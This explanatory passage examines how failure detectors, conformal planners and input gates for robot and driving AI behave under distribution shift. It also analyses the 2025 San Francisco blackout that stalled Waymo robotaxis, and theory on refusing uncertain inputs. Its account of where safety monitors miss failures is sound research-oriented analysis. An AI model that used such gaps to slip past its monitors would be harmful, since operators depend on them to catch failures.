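In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare the detector for shifts by running the policies again with extra objects on the table, cluttered backgrounds or reworded instructions. They used these runs together with the ordinary ones to train the probe and set the threshold. They then tested SAFECAST on a real arm under stronger changes, including new objects, new tasks, different lighting and different starting positions.

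They report F1, a measure that combines two rates. Precision is the share of alarms that are followed by a failure, and recall is the share of failures that trigger an alarm. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

F1 = 2 × detected failures / (2 × detected failures + false alarms + missed failures).

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that detects nothing. The results are averaged over nine settings of α from 10% to 90%. I derived the share of failed runs from the score in the third column.

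| Policy and setting | Failed runs | Always raise the alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, real robot | 58% | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 62% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| π0, simulation | 36% | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 71% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

On the real robot running π0, both detectors have lower F1 scores than a trivial detector that raises the alarm on every run. If 58 of 100 runs fail, the trivial detector catches all 58 failures and raises 42 false alarms, so its F1 is 116/158, or 0.73. It is useless in practice because the robot would never finish a task. F1 doesn't reflect this because it doesn't count successful runs that are correctly left alone, and the trivial detector's F1 rises as more runs fail.

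A detector can therefore have a lower F1 than the device and still be useful. One that caught 20 of the 58 failures with no false alarms would score 0.51. But it would miss the other 38, and the low scores in the trial also imply many missed failures. When 58% of runs fail, a detector with an F1 of 0.41 catches at most 44% of the failures, however many false alarms it raises, and one with an F1 of 0.54 catches at most 64%.

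The averages include settings that permit false alarms on most successful runs. At α = 10%, a more practical choice, F1 on the real robot with π0 was 0.17 for SAFE and 0.30 for SAFECAST, which means the detectors caught at most about 16% and 31% of the failures. Both scores rose steadily with α, as the detectors came closer to raising the alarm on every run, but neither reached 0.73 at any setting.

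The detectors did much better in simulation. At α = 10%, SAFECAST raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.90 for π0 and from 0.88 to 0.94 for OpenVLA, well above the scores for constant alarms. One likely reason is that simulation provided more data. For π0, Rajaprakash and colleagues had 452 ordinary simulated runs to train the probe but only 44 real ones, and 14 successful real runs for the ordinary threshold. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because they had about as few real runs for π0-FAST, where SAFECAST did better than constant alarms.

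Staging shifts beforehand helped. SAFECAST had a higher average F1 than SAFE in all four settings, and on a second measure, similar to ROC-AUC, the improvement was statistically significant in three of them. Training the probe in simulation and setting its threshold on real runs with staged changes also worked better than using only the small set of real runs (F1 of 0.52 against 0.48). Rajaprakash and colleagues state that none of this restores the formal guarantee under arbitrary shift.

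### Limiting missed failures as well

Engineers can also limit missed failures by using failed runs to set the threshold. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* with a detector called VLA-TuG, which they developed on 228 simulated tasks and 8 real ones. They count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the mistake. They used a separate AI model to mark the point in each failed run's video when the mistake became apparent or a person would have taken over. The detector's probe learns only from the part of a failed run before this point, so that it recognises runs that are about to fail rather than runs that already have.

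The engineers choose two targets, such as false alarms on at most 20% of successful runs and timely alarms on at least 35% of failed ones. The calibration then tests candidate thresholds:

1. Count the false alarms among the successful calibration runs. Use the binomial distribution to compute how likely so few would be if the true rate were 20%.
2. Count the missed or late alarms among the failed runs, and compute how likely so few would be if the true detection rate were only 35%.
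3. Accept the threshold if both probabilities are very small. The cutoff is stricter than for a single test because the procedure tries many thresholds.
4. If no threshold passes, issue no certificate.

With 90% confidence, every accepted threshold meets both targets on new runs exchangeable with the calibration runs. The procedure can also show before deployment that a detector isn't good enough for the chosen targets, whereas the usual conformal methods return a threshold however poor the detector is.

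Podolinsky and colleagues tested the certificates in 14 simulated experiments that held out particular tasks, combinations of familiar elements, or whole skills such as stacking. For each limit on false alarms, they chose the highest detection target that they could certify in at least half of the experiments. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every certified experiment. The next table gives the results on unseen tasks, with two conformal methods for comparison:

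| False-alarm limit | Detection target | Certified experiments | False-alarm limit held | Detection target held | Limit held, max-conformal | Limit held, functional conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
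| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

The functional method is the one SAFE uses. The max-conformal method sets a constant threshold from the highest score in each successful run.

The false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of the certified experiments. The paper's introduction compares this with 0–21% for the baselines, but that range covers only the max-conformal method. The functional method reached 29%. The abstract describes the bounds on both kinds of error as valid in up to 86% of runs, against at most 21% for baselines, but both figures cover only false alarms. The detection target held in 57–90% of the certified experiments, and the baselines have no such target.

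The comparison also favours VLA-TuG because it leaves out the experiments in which VLA-TuG issued no certificate, but counts all 14 for the conformal methods, which cannot abstain. VLA-TuG issued a certificate whose false-alarm limit held in four to six of the 14 experiments. Its thresholds also include a safety margin. At a limit of 15%, the false-alarm rate was about 5% on familiar tasks, so it could rise to about 10% on unseen ones without exceeding the limit. The limits seem to have held because of this margin and because VLA-TuG issued no certificate in some experiments, since nothing in the procedure accounts for shift.

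The procedure needs a lot of data to certify strict limits. In half of the experiments, Podolinsky and colleagues could not certify a 10% false-alarm limit together with even a 10% detection rate. With their cutoff, a 10% limit requires at least 57 successful calibration runs with no false alarms, and they had between 66 and 90 successful runs. The two conformal thresholds did best at this limit, holding in seven and five of the 14 experiments.

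The real robot had only 12 to 14 successful calibration runs in each experiment. Even with no false alarms, that is too few to certify a false-alarm limit below about 35%, so Podolinsky and colleagues left the real robot out of this test. They did measure the share of failures the detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. It caught 48% on familiar real tasks and 26% on a task it had not seen. Random alarms at the start of a run would catch 20%, and SAFE caught 25%.

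If engineers know how often the policy fails, the two targets together also limit the share of alarms that are false. About 58% of the simulated runs failed, so with the targets of 20% and 35%, at least 71% of alarms come from runs that fail. For a policy that failed in only 5% of its runs, the same targets would guarantee a share of only about 8%. A detector can therefore meet both targets even if most of its alarms on a reliable robot are false, and operators may start to ignore them.

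### A planner that uses a radius

Unlike these detectors, the planner in *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a radius. It plans paths for a vehicle that moves among other agents, such as cars or pedestrians. At every step, it predicts where those agents will be over the next few seconds, draws a region around each predicted position, and chooses a path that avoids all the regions.

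Conformal prediction sets the size of the regions. Each run's score is its largest scaled prediction error over all agents and times, so one threshold covers the whole run. Rahaman and colleagues assume that how other agents move depends on a quantity the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model to generate typical prediction errors for each value of this quantity. During operation, the vehicle observes the current value, generates matching errors and calibrates on them. A radius accounts for the difference between the generated and real errors.

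If the true difference is within the radius and the planner finds a permitted path at every step, the vehicle avoids collisions for the whole run with at least the chosen probability. Rahaman and colleagues say plainly that the size of the shift can't be known without prior knowledge. They propose three ways to estimate it:

- Record some runs in the new environment and measure the distance between their scores and the generated ones.
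- Calculate an upper bound from the diffusion model's own errors, which the engineers also have to measure on data from the new environment.
- If there are no data from the new environment, use data from the most similar known ones.

The planner was tested in ORCA, a crowd simulator, with one vehicle and two other agents in a two-lane corridor. In the calibration runs, the other agents kept to their lanes. In ten test environments, they moved slightly faster and drifted sideways, a little further in each environment than in the one before. The diffusion model was trained on every second environment. Four of the remaining five lay between training environments, and the fifth was one small step outside the training range.

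The target was 90% coverage. A planner that calibrated only on the original runs often collided when it planned its whole path at the start. Using generated errors without a radius also led to some collisions. With a radius, either measured on test data or calculated from the model's errors, the planner kept the target coverage and had almost no collisions in all ten environments. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when coverage was poor, so a low collision rate is weak evidence that the regions were right.

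The version with a calculated radius has a gap in its proof. The calculation bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, a kind of average movement, but the planner treats the result as a bound on the largest movement. If a quarter of the prediction errors grow by 2 units and the rest stay the same, the 2-Wasserstein distance is 1. Adding 1 to the threshold could then leave coverage at 65% instead of 90%. The calculation also needs a smoothness constant for the network, which Rahaman and colleagues estimate as the largest value found among random pairs of points. That estimate can be too low, so the result isn't a strict upper bound. The good coverage in the simulator supports this radius only for the ten environments tested.

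### Choosing the radius in the field

Measuring the radius on data from the new environment would be more practical for this planner than for the robot that asks whether a path is clear. A few seconds after predicting a pedestrian's position, the vehicle sees where the pedestrian went, so apart from tracking errors it can collect target labels without anyone's help. It could drive slowly with wide margins at first and rely on the measured radius later, as long as people's behaviour didn't change again.

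The radius would still be unknown when the vehicle first encountered a new environment. Using a radius from similar environments works only if the observed quantity captures what has changed. In the simulator, this quantity was the average sideways speed of the other agents, and the researchers created the shift by making those agents drift sideways. For a real vehicle, someone would have to choose the right quantity before the change. People leaving a building during a fire alarm might have the same average sideways speed as an ordinary crowd but react differently to a vehicle in their way. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the vehicle's own behaviour to future work.

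Speed is another obstacle. The simulated vehicle had a time step of 125 milliseconds. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, but generating 500 to 1,000 errors raised the total to somewhere under 500 milliseconds.

### From staged shifts to unknown ones

If staged environments were drawn at random from those a robot will meet, engineers could calculate how far a good record generalizes. A bound that held in 59 out of 59 environments would, with 95% confidence, hold in at least 95% of all such environments. Only eight of the VLA-TuG experiments each held out a different skill. A perfect record in those eight would show, with the same confidence, only that the bound holds in at least 69% of cases, and the actual record was worse.

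Researchers choose test changes that they can think of, build with the objects at hand and repeat without breaking the robot, rather than drawing them at random. The success rate therefore applies only to the changes they selected. It can't be used to calculate the robot's probability of success under a change that nobody tested, such as a burst pipe.

Adding more kinds of change to the training and calibration data doesn't necessarily help with kinds that were left out. Rajaprakash and colleagues added simulated runs with new lighting, new table surfaces and unusual sentence forms. On a separate set of shifted tests, this larger mix generally gave a lower F1 than data with only extra objects and reworded instructions. When they told the robot to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate, the success rate of the π0 policy fell from above 90% to about 50%, apparently because it often carried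 out the task it had learned instead.

Staged trials are more reliable for ruling out a guarantee than for confirming one. SAFE exceeded its false-alarm limit when only the task changed, so engineers have good reason not to rely on that limit in an unfamiliar building. When a bound holds, they learn how it behaves under that particular change and how much margin was left. Robots have to work outside the laboratory, in large numbers and for a long time, to encounter changes that nobody selected.

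## A deployed driving fleet in a city blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco while hundreds of driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, were on the streets. Many of them stopped at dark traffic lights and stayed there, although Waymo had programmed them with a rule for unlit signals.

### The foundation model in the driving system

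Waymo builds its driving software around a foundation model, which it describes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A sensor encoder combines data from cameras, radar and laser scanners for quick reactions. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on an otherwise clear road. A decoder uses both outputs to predict how other road users will move and to propose a path for the car. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it. Separate onboard software checks the paths they generate.

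Waymo attributes the stalled cars to slow responses from its remote staff and doesn't mention a fault in this model. Fortune quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". Neither account identifies which part of the software decides that a car needs help. The blackout is therefore mainly evidence about the fallback around a foundation-model component.

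### The afternoon and evening of the outage

The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, when some 130,000 customers had no power, according to the local utility (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also send a confirmation request to a remote worker and wait for the answer. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

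In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo started to bring cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed down. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and directed the cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves. Service resumed the next day in most of the city.

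Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, or about two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. It also counted more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars crossed that day, so the rule worked most of the time.

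The city's records suggest more disruption. In its *Reply Comments* (2026), the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked fire crews at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge that Waymo describes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, including 53 minutes on one. The hotline, a second fallback, became overloaded during the same event as the first.

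Waymo has since changed the software. Its director of product management told city supervisors in March 2026 that the company can now mark a region as blacked out, and that cars there can then cross dark signals without sending a request, according to ABC7 News. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert.

### One cause, many requests

A dark signal was not a new input. The unusual part was that so many cars reached one at the same time. A company can plan its staffing from the average number of requests if cars need help independently of each other, but not if a single event makes hundreds of them need it at once. The following calculation is illustrative, and its numbers are not Waymo's:

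1. A city has 800 driverless cars and 10 remote workers. Each request takes a minute, so the workers can answer 600 per hour.
2. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request about once every ten hours, for various reasons. This makes 80 requests per hour. If they are independent, a new request finds all ten workers busy less than twice in a million times.
3. In a blackout, every moving car reaches 15 dark signals per hour. It sends a request at one in ten of them, as it would on any other day. The fleet now generates 1,200 requests per hour, twice as many as the workers can answer.
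4. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 400 cars are waiting and the other 400 generate 600 requests per hour. Each wait then lasts 40 minutes.

Nearly 160 cars are waiting after the first 20 minutes, although each car follows the same rule as before. Ten more workers would only just keep up with demand and would have almost nothing to do on other days. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If cars in a known blackout send a request at only one dark signal in 50, the total falls to 240 requests per hour, which ten workers can handle easily.

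Waymo's software change works this way. It also removes human checks in the conditions where the cars had requested them most, and it requires somebody to notice the outage and mark the right area. An earthquake could lead cars to request checks for many other reasons, and a setting for blackouts wouldn't prevent those requests.

Real queues can be worse than this one. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, observes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Each request would then take longer as the queue grew. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed about 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide in March 2026, but we can't tell from this how many were available to San Francisco on the evening of the blackout.

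A radius for single images would not have revealed the risk of this failure. Suppose the cars in the example drive 16 hours a day and the blackout lasts six hours, or 0.1% of their driving time in a year. Even if every image during the blackout differed from the calibration data, the total variation distance over the year would be only about 0.001. The worst-case error rate for an image would rise by a tenth of a percentage point, even though half the fleet stood still. The length of the queue depends on how the inputs of different cars occur together, which an ambiguity set for single images does not limit.

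To calibrate the fallback itself, a company would have to treat a whole day of the fleet as one example. The 7,000 dark signals of 20 December would then count as a single observation. The company would need at least 999 days of records to set a conformal threshold that a new day's peak in requests has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding. Those days would also have to be exchangeable with the new one, which is doubtful for a fleet that grows every month.

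### The crash record

Waymo's cars nevertheless crash much less often than human drivers. Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human rates come from police-reported crashes in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
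|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated as if the human rates were exact and the crashes independent. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and gives results for the first 56.7 million miles.

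An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison included only drivers of recent car models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

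This is good evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers in these places during this period, and it didn't require choosing a radius. For a city deciding whether to keep the service, it is more useful than a theorem with a guessed radius. The record includes the day of the blackout, and Waymo told the city's supervisors that its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident. The cars may well have avoided collisions by stopping when in doubt. But the comparison counts only crashes, so it includes another driver hitting a stalled taxi but not a 40-minute delay to an ambulance.

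A low average crash rate is also weak evidence of safety in rare conditions. If a condition makes up one mile in 100,000, the fleet has driven about 2,700 miles in it, and human drivers would average about 0.01 injury crashes over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had injury crashes 50 times as often as human drivers in that condition, there would be a 60% chance that the record contained none from it.

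### Freeway construction zones

The crash comparison uses human rates for surface streets and excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence about a separate problem the cars had in 2026 at freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall notice that Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes 13 events. In Phoenix, cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes the events to software that failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The notice doesn't mention whether Waymo had tested such closures beforehand.

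Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, presumably because every car that reaches a closure encounters much the same scene. Errors can therefore cluster by cause, as requests for help did in the blackout. An interval that treated these events as independent would be too narrow.

By 29 June, Waymo had installed new software on all its driverless cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that California barred them from its freeways in November because of a series of incidents in active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and issued another recall, for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep going, but was still working on the remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so even a comparison that included freeways would not have revealed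 them.

### Missing comparisons and near misses

Nobody has assigned the same trips at random to Waymo's cars and human drivers, and Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. For example, it can't adjust the human rates for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. The company also decides when its cars drive. Suspending service during the blackout was sensible, and Koopman thinks Waymo should have done it sooner, but it kept the fleet from accumulating miles in the most unusual conditions. The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software, while a guarantee from a calibration set applies to one fixed version.

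Companies have to report crashes, including minor ones, to the federal regulator. These reports are hard to interpret without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses them to compare the types of crashes across all reporting companies, but can't calculate crash rates from them.

Information about stalls and near misses is much less complete. At a conference with the state regulator in January 2026, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. At the hearing in March, it declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. The city can't supply the missing data from its own records because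 its staff put emergency work ahead of documenting incidents.

Knowing on how many earlier days the queue of requests nearly overflowed would help engineers estimate the risk of another failure, but the public record doesn't include that number. There was at least one warning about the hotline. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency in San Francisco, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. This episode is public because SFMTA described it in a footnote to its filing about the blackout.

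## Refusing inputs the component was not calibrated for

Engineers can check each input before it reaches the component and admit it only if it resembles the calibration data. When this check, called a gate, rejects an input, the system switches to its fallback. The error guarantee then only has to hold for admitted inputs. Waymo's software applies the same principle when it refers some dark traffic signals to a person instead of letting the car decide alone.

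The coverage guarantee holds for admitted images from the calibration distribution if the engineers fix the gate's refusal rule first, pass the calibration images through the gate, and set the conformal threshold on those it admits. A new admitted image is then still exchangeable with the admitted calibration images. If the engineers calibrate on all images and add the gate afterwards, coverage among admitted images may be lower than they measured.

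### Limits on the site and the instructions

Some gates need no learning. The robot's owner can keep it on one mapped floor, bolt the camera at a fixed height, leave the lamps on and accept only 20 instructions from a menu. The instruction check is exact because software can compare each instruction with the menu. It also prevents the loss of coverage that occurs when somebody adds new class names to a model's list.

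Physical limits remove causes of input change, and engineers can justify them without data. For example, a camera on a fixed mount will not produce images from a new height. But each limit covers only a cause that somebody has identified. Restricting a robot to mapped floors does not prevent a burst pipe from flooding one of them. A moisture sensor on the bumper would stop the robot at the water regardless of the camera image, but a company would install one only if it had thought of flooding.

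### A learned gate and the burst pipe

A learned gate computes a novelty score for each image, such as the distance between its embedding and those of familiar images, and refuses images above a threshold. Conformal prediction can limit false refusals. If engineers set the threshold at the 951st-lowest of 1,000 scores from ordinary images, the gate has at most a 5% chance of refusing a new ordinary image.

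Suppose the gate also stops 90% of floodwater images. Out of 1,000 images after the pipe bursts, this happens:

1. The gate refuses 45 of the 900 dry images and admits 855. The model is wrong on 5% of these, or about 43.
2. It refuses 90 of the 100 floodwater images and admits 10. At worst, the model is wrong on all of them.
3. Of the 865 admitted images, 1.2% are new and at most 6.1% lead to an error. Without the gate, the limit was 14.5%.

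This calculation assumes that refusals don't raise the error rate on the dry images that remain. If the gate removed only dry images that the model would have got right, the limit would be 6.4%, so the assumption matters little here. The share of new inputs that the gate stops matters much more:

| New inputs stopped | New inputs among those admitted | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 6.1% |
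| 50% | 5.5% | 10.2% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 12.2% |
| 0% | 10.5% | 14.9% |

A gate that refuses some dry images but no flooded ones is slightly worse than no gate, because it raises the share of flooded images among those it lets through.

The engineers can measure the 90% detection rate only on the novel inputs they have collected, perhaps images of smoke, snow and mirrored walls. A still puddle may look much more like a polished floor than these do, and the gate might admit nearly every image of one. Calibration on ordinary images can't reveal this, since it controls only false refusals. To justify the 6.1%, the engineers need a detection rate for a hazard they have never photographed, which is about as hard to get as a radius.

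### When detecting new inputs is impossible

Researchers call the gate's task out-of-distribution detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when an algorithm can learn it from familiar data alone in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. To count as learning, the algorithm's results must approach those of the best available detector as the data grow, for every combination of familiar and new inputs in some family. If the family includes all combinations, no algorithm can do this, because familiar and new inputs may overlap. For example, if a glossy dry floor and a wet floor can produce the same image, the best decision about that image depends on how often each occurs, but the training data contain only dry floors.

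Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can remain impossible even if no input is both familiar and new. Any finite set of training images is compatible with infinitely many distributions of familiar inputs, and new inputs may lie in the gaps between the images. They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If a family of familiar and new distributions can divide arbitrarily large sets of inputs into familiar and new in every possible way, with any probabilities within each part, then no number of training images fixed in advance is enough for the whole family.

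The impossibility lapses under further conditions:

| Known in addition to "no overlap" | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| New inputs are more than a known distance from all familiar ones | Yes |
| The familiar or the new inputs have a smooth probability density | Yes |
| The familiar inputs form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points | No, in two or more dimensions |
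| The familiar inputs form a convex set and have a probability density | Yes, but nobody can fix the number of images beforehand |

When the distance is known or the density is smooth, engineers can set the number of images in advance if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size.

If every new image is known to be more than τ away from every familiar one, a simple gate can admit all images within τ of a training image and refuse the rest. It never admits a new image, and it wrongly refuses familiar images less often as the training images fill the familiar region.

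For the robot, τ is hard to choose. The gate refuses the black cable only if τ is below 22 units of pixel distance. At that setting, it also refuses a familiar corridor in half the light, which is about 97 units from the original image, unless the engineers also photographed the corridor at intermediate brightness levels. If ten conditions vary independently and each needs five steps, the engineers need nearly 10 million images. τ is also a kind of radius, measured between single images instead of distributions, and the engineers would have to justify its value for hazards they have not seen.

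Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some cases. When familiar and new inputs don't overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but the number is so large that the result has no practical value. A more useful result is that detection is learnable when new images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri think that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and new inputs, which images of a flood may or may not have.

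### Refusing when the data do not settle the answer

Engineers do not need to recognise novel inputs if they refuse every input whose answer the training data leave open. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, analyse a learner that starts from a known class of classifiers and keeps those that fit every training label. It guarantees an answer only where all of these agree. If the true rule belongs to the class, it is among those kept, so every guaranteed answer is correct under any shift in the inputs. The learner would refuse the floodwater images, which have opposite answers in Zhao's two worlds, as long as the class contains both rules.

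A learner that never makes a mistake may refuse too much, or need too much data. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore allows a small error rate. The method, called Rejectron, receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs from the deployment:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no mistakes on the training examples.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on all training examples but disagrees with it on many deployment inputs.
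3. Refuse every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until every classifier that agrees with h on all training examples disagrees with it on at most a small share ε of the deployment inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs not yet refused.

The true rule is always one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs, counting only those it still answers, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs and the search would continue. The method also never refuses a training example, so it refuses few new inputs from the training distribution.

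Rejectron needs the batch because a classifier with a single weak spot can fail constantly if inputs keep coming from that spot. Such an input looks normal on its own but suspicious in a dense cluster. In Goldwasser and colleagues' experiments with handwritten letters, a related method trained on lower-case letters mostly refused capitals or letters that an adversary had repeated. The robot has no such batch when it reaches its first flooded corridor, but it could use a batch from the first day to decide what to refuse on the second.

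The theorem places no limit on the distance between training and deployment inputs. With n examples of each kind, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the mistakes make up at most 2ε of all deployment inputs, and the method refuses at most a share ε of inputs from the training distribution, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way using two labels. The 2ε limit applies to mistakes as a share of all inputs, including refused ones. If the method refuses half of the inputs, the error rate among those it answers can be as high as 4ε.

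The limit on refusals still depends on a distance between distributions, because the share of deployment inputs that the method refuses is at most the share it refuses in training plus the total variation distance. For the burst pipe, if the method refuses 5% of ordinary images, the limit is 15%. For a new camera that makes every image slightly darker, the distance is 1 and the method may refuse everything. If an engineer underestimates the shift, the robot may therefore stop too often, whereas with an ambiguity set it would make too many errors. Stopping too often is the better outcome if the robot can stop safely.

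### Why the theorem does not cover large networks

The formula requires a great deal of data even for simple classes. Suppose the engineers leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only one linear layer on its 512-number embeddings, which gives a VC dimension of 513. To limit mistakes to 5% with 95% confidence, they need about 127 million labelled images and as many unlabelled ones from the new building. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, no method can improve on the square root in the formula by more than logarithmic factors. A network's VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. At a VC dimension of a billion, it takes about 900 billion images to bring the limit on mistakes below 100%.

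Using large networks as the class causes another problem. They can fit almost any labels, so for most unfamiliar images, and many familiar ones, some network agrees with h on the whole training set but disagrees with it on that image. Rejectron would therefore refuse nearly everything. It also requires a procedure that finds the classifier in the class with the fewest errors, which ordinary network training doesn't guarantee.

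The assumption that the true rule belongs to the class is hard to check for a linear layer on embeddings, because a shallow and a deep puddle may have identical embeddings. If the best classifier in the class still has an error rate of η in both places, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals much below √η, which is about 10% when η = 1%, up to a constant factor. The theory also assumes the rule stays the same, so it does not cover a manager's decision that strip curtains now count as clear.

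### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, move the decision from single inputs to the deployment as a whole. Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. It either rejects the deployment or accepts it and returns a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

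- Whenever the learner accepts, the classifier's error rate in the deployment is at most ε.
- If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of the input's coordinates. If any moment up to a chosen degree differs too much between training and deployment, the learner rejects the deployment data. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If all moments up to a high enough degree match, the fitted polynomial and one that approximates the true rule will nearly agree in deployment if they nearly agree in training.

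The test does not need to bound total variation distance, which is impossible from samples, because it only has to detect differences that matter to a simple class of rules. Klivans and colleagues prove guarantees for halfspaces (classifiers with a flat boundary), intersections of halfspaces, decision trees and small logical formulas. The training inputs must follow a Gaussian distribution, a similar well-behaved one, or a uniform distribution over binary strings. No such guarantee exists for a vision-language model that reads camera images.

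Moving the test to the embeddings would not be enough. Embeddings of different scenes tend to form clusters rather than follow a Gaussian distribution, and the number of moments grows quickly with their degree. A 512-number embedding has about 131,000 moments of degree two and 2.9 billion up to degree four. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for some richer classes, every method with this guarantee has a running time that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, even though ordinary learning is much faster.

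If no classifier in the class is accurate in both training and deployment, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the smallest possible sum of the two error rates. The engineers can't measure this sum without labels from deployment. The learner may also reject a deployment after a harmless change, since it only has to accept when the deployment inputs follow exactly the same distribution as the training inputs. But its test runs before the robot acts on any answer. Extending the test to pretrained networks would be valuable.

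### Trials on robots

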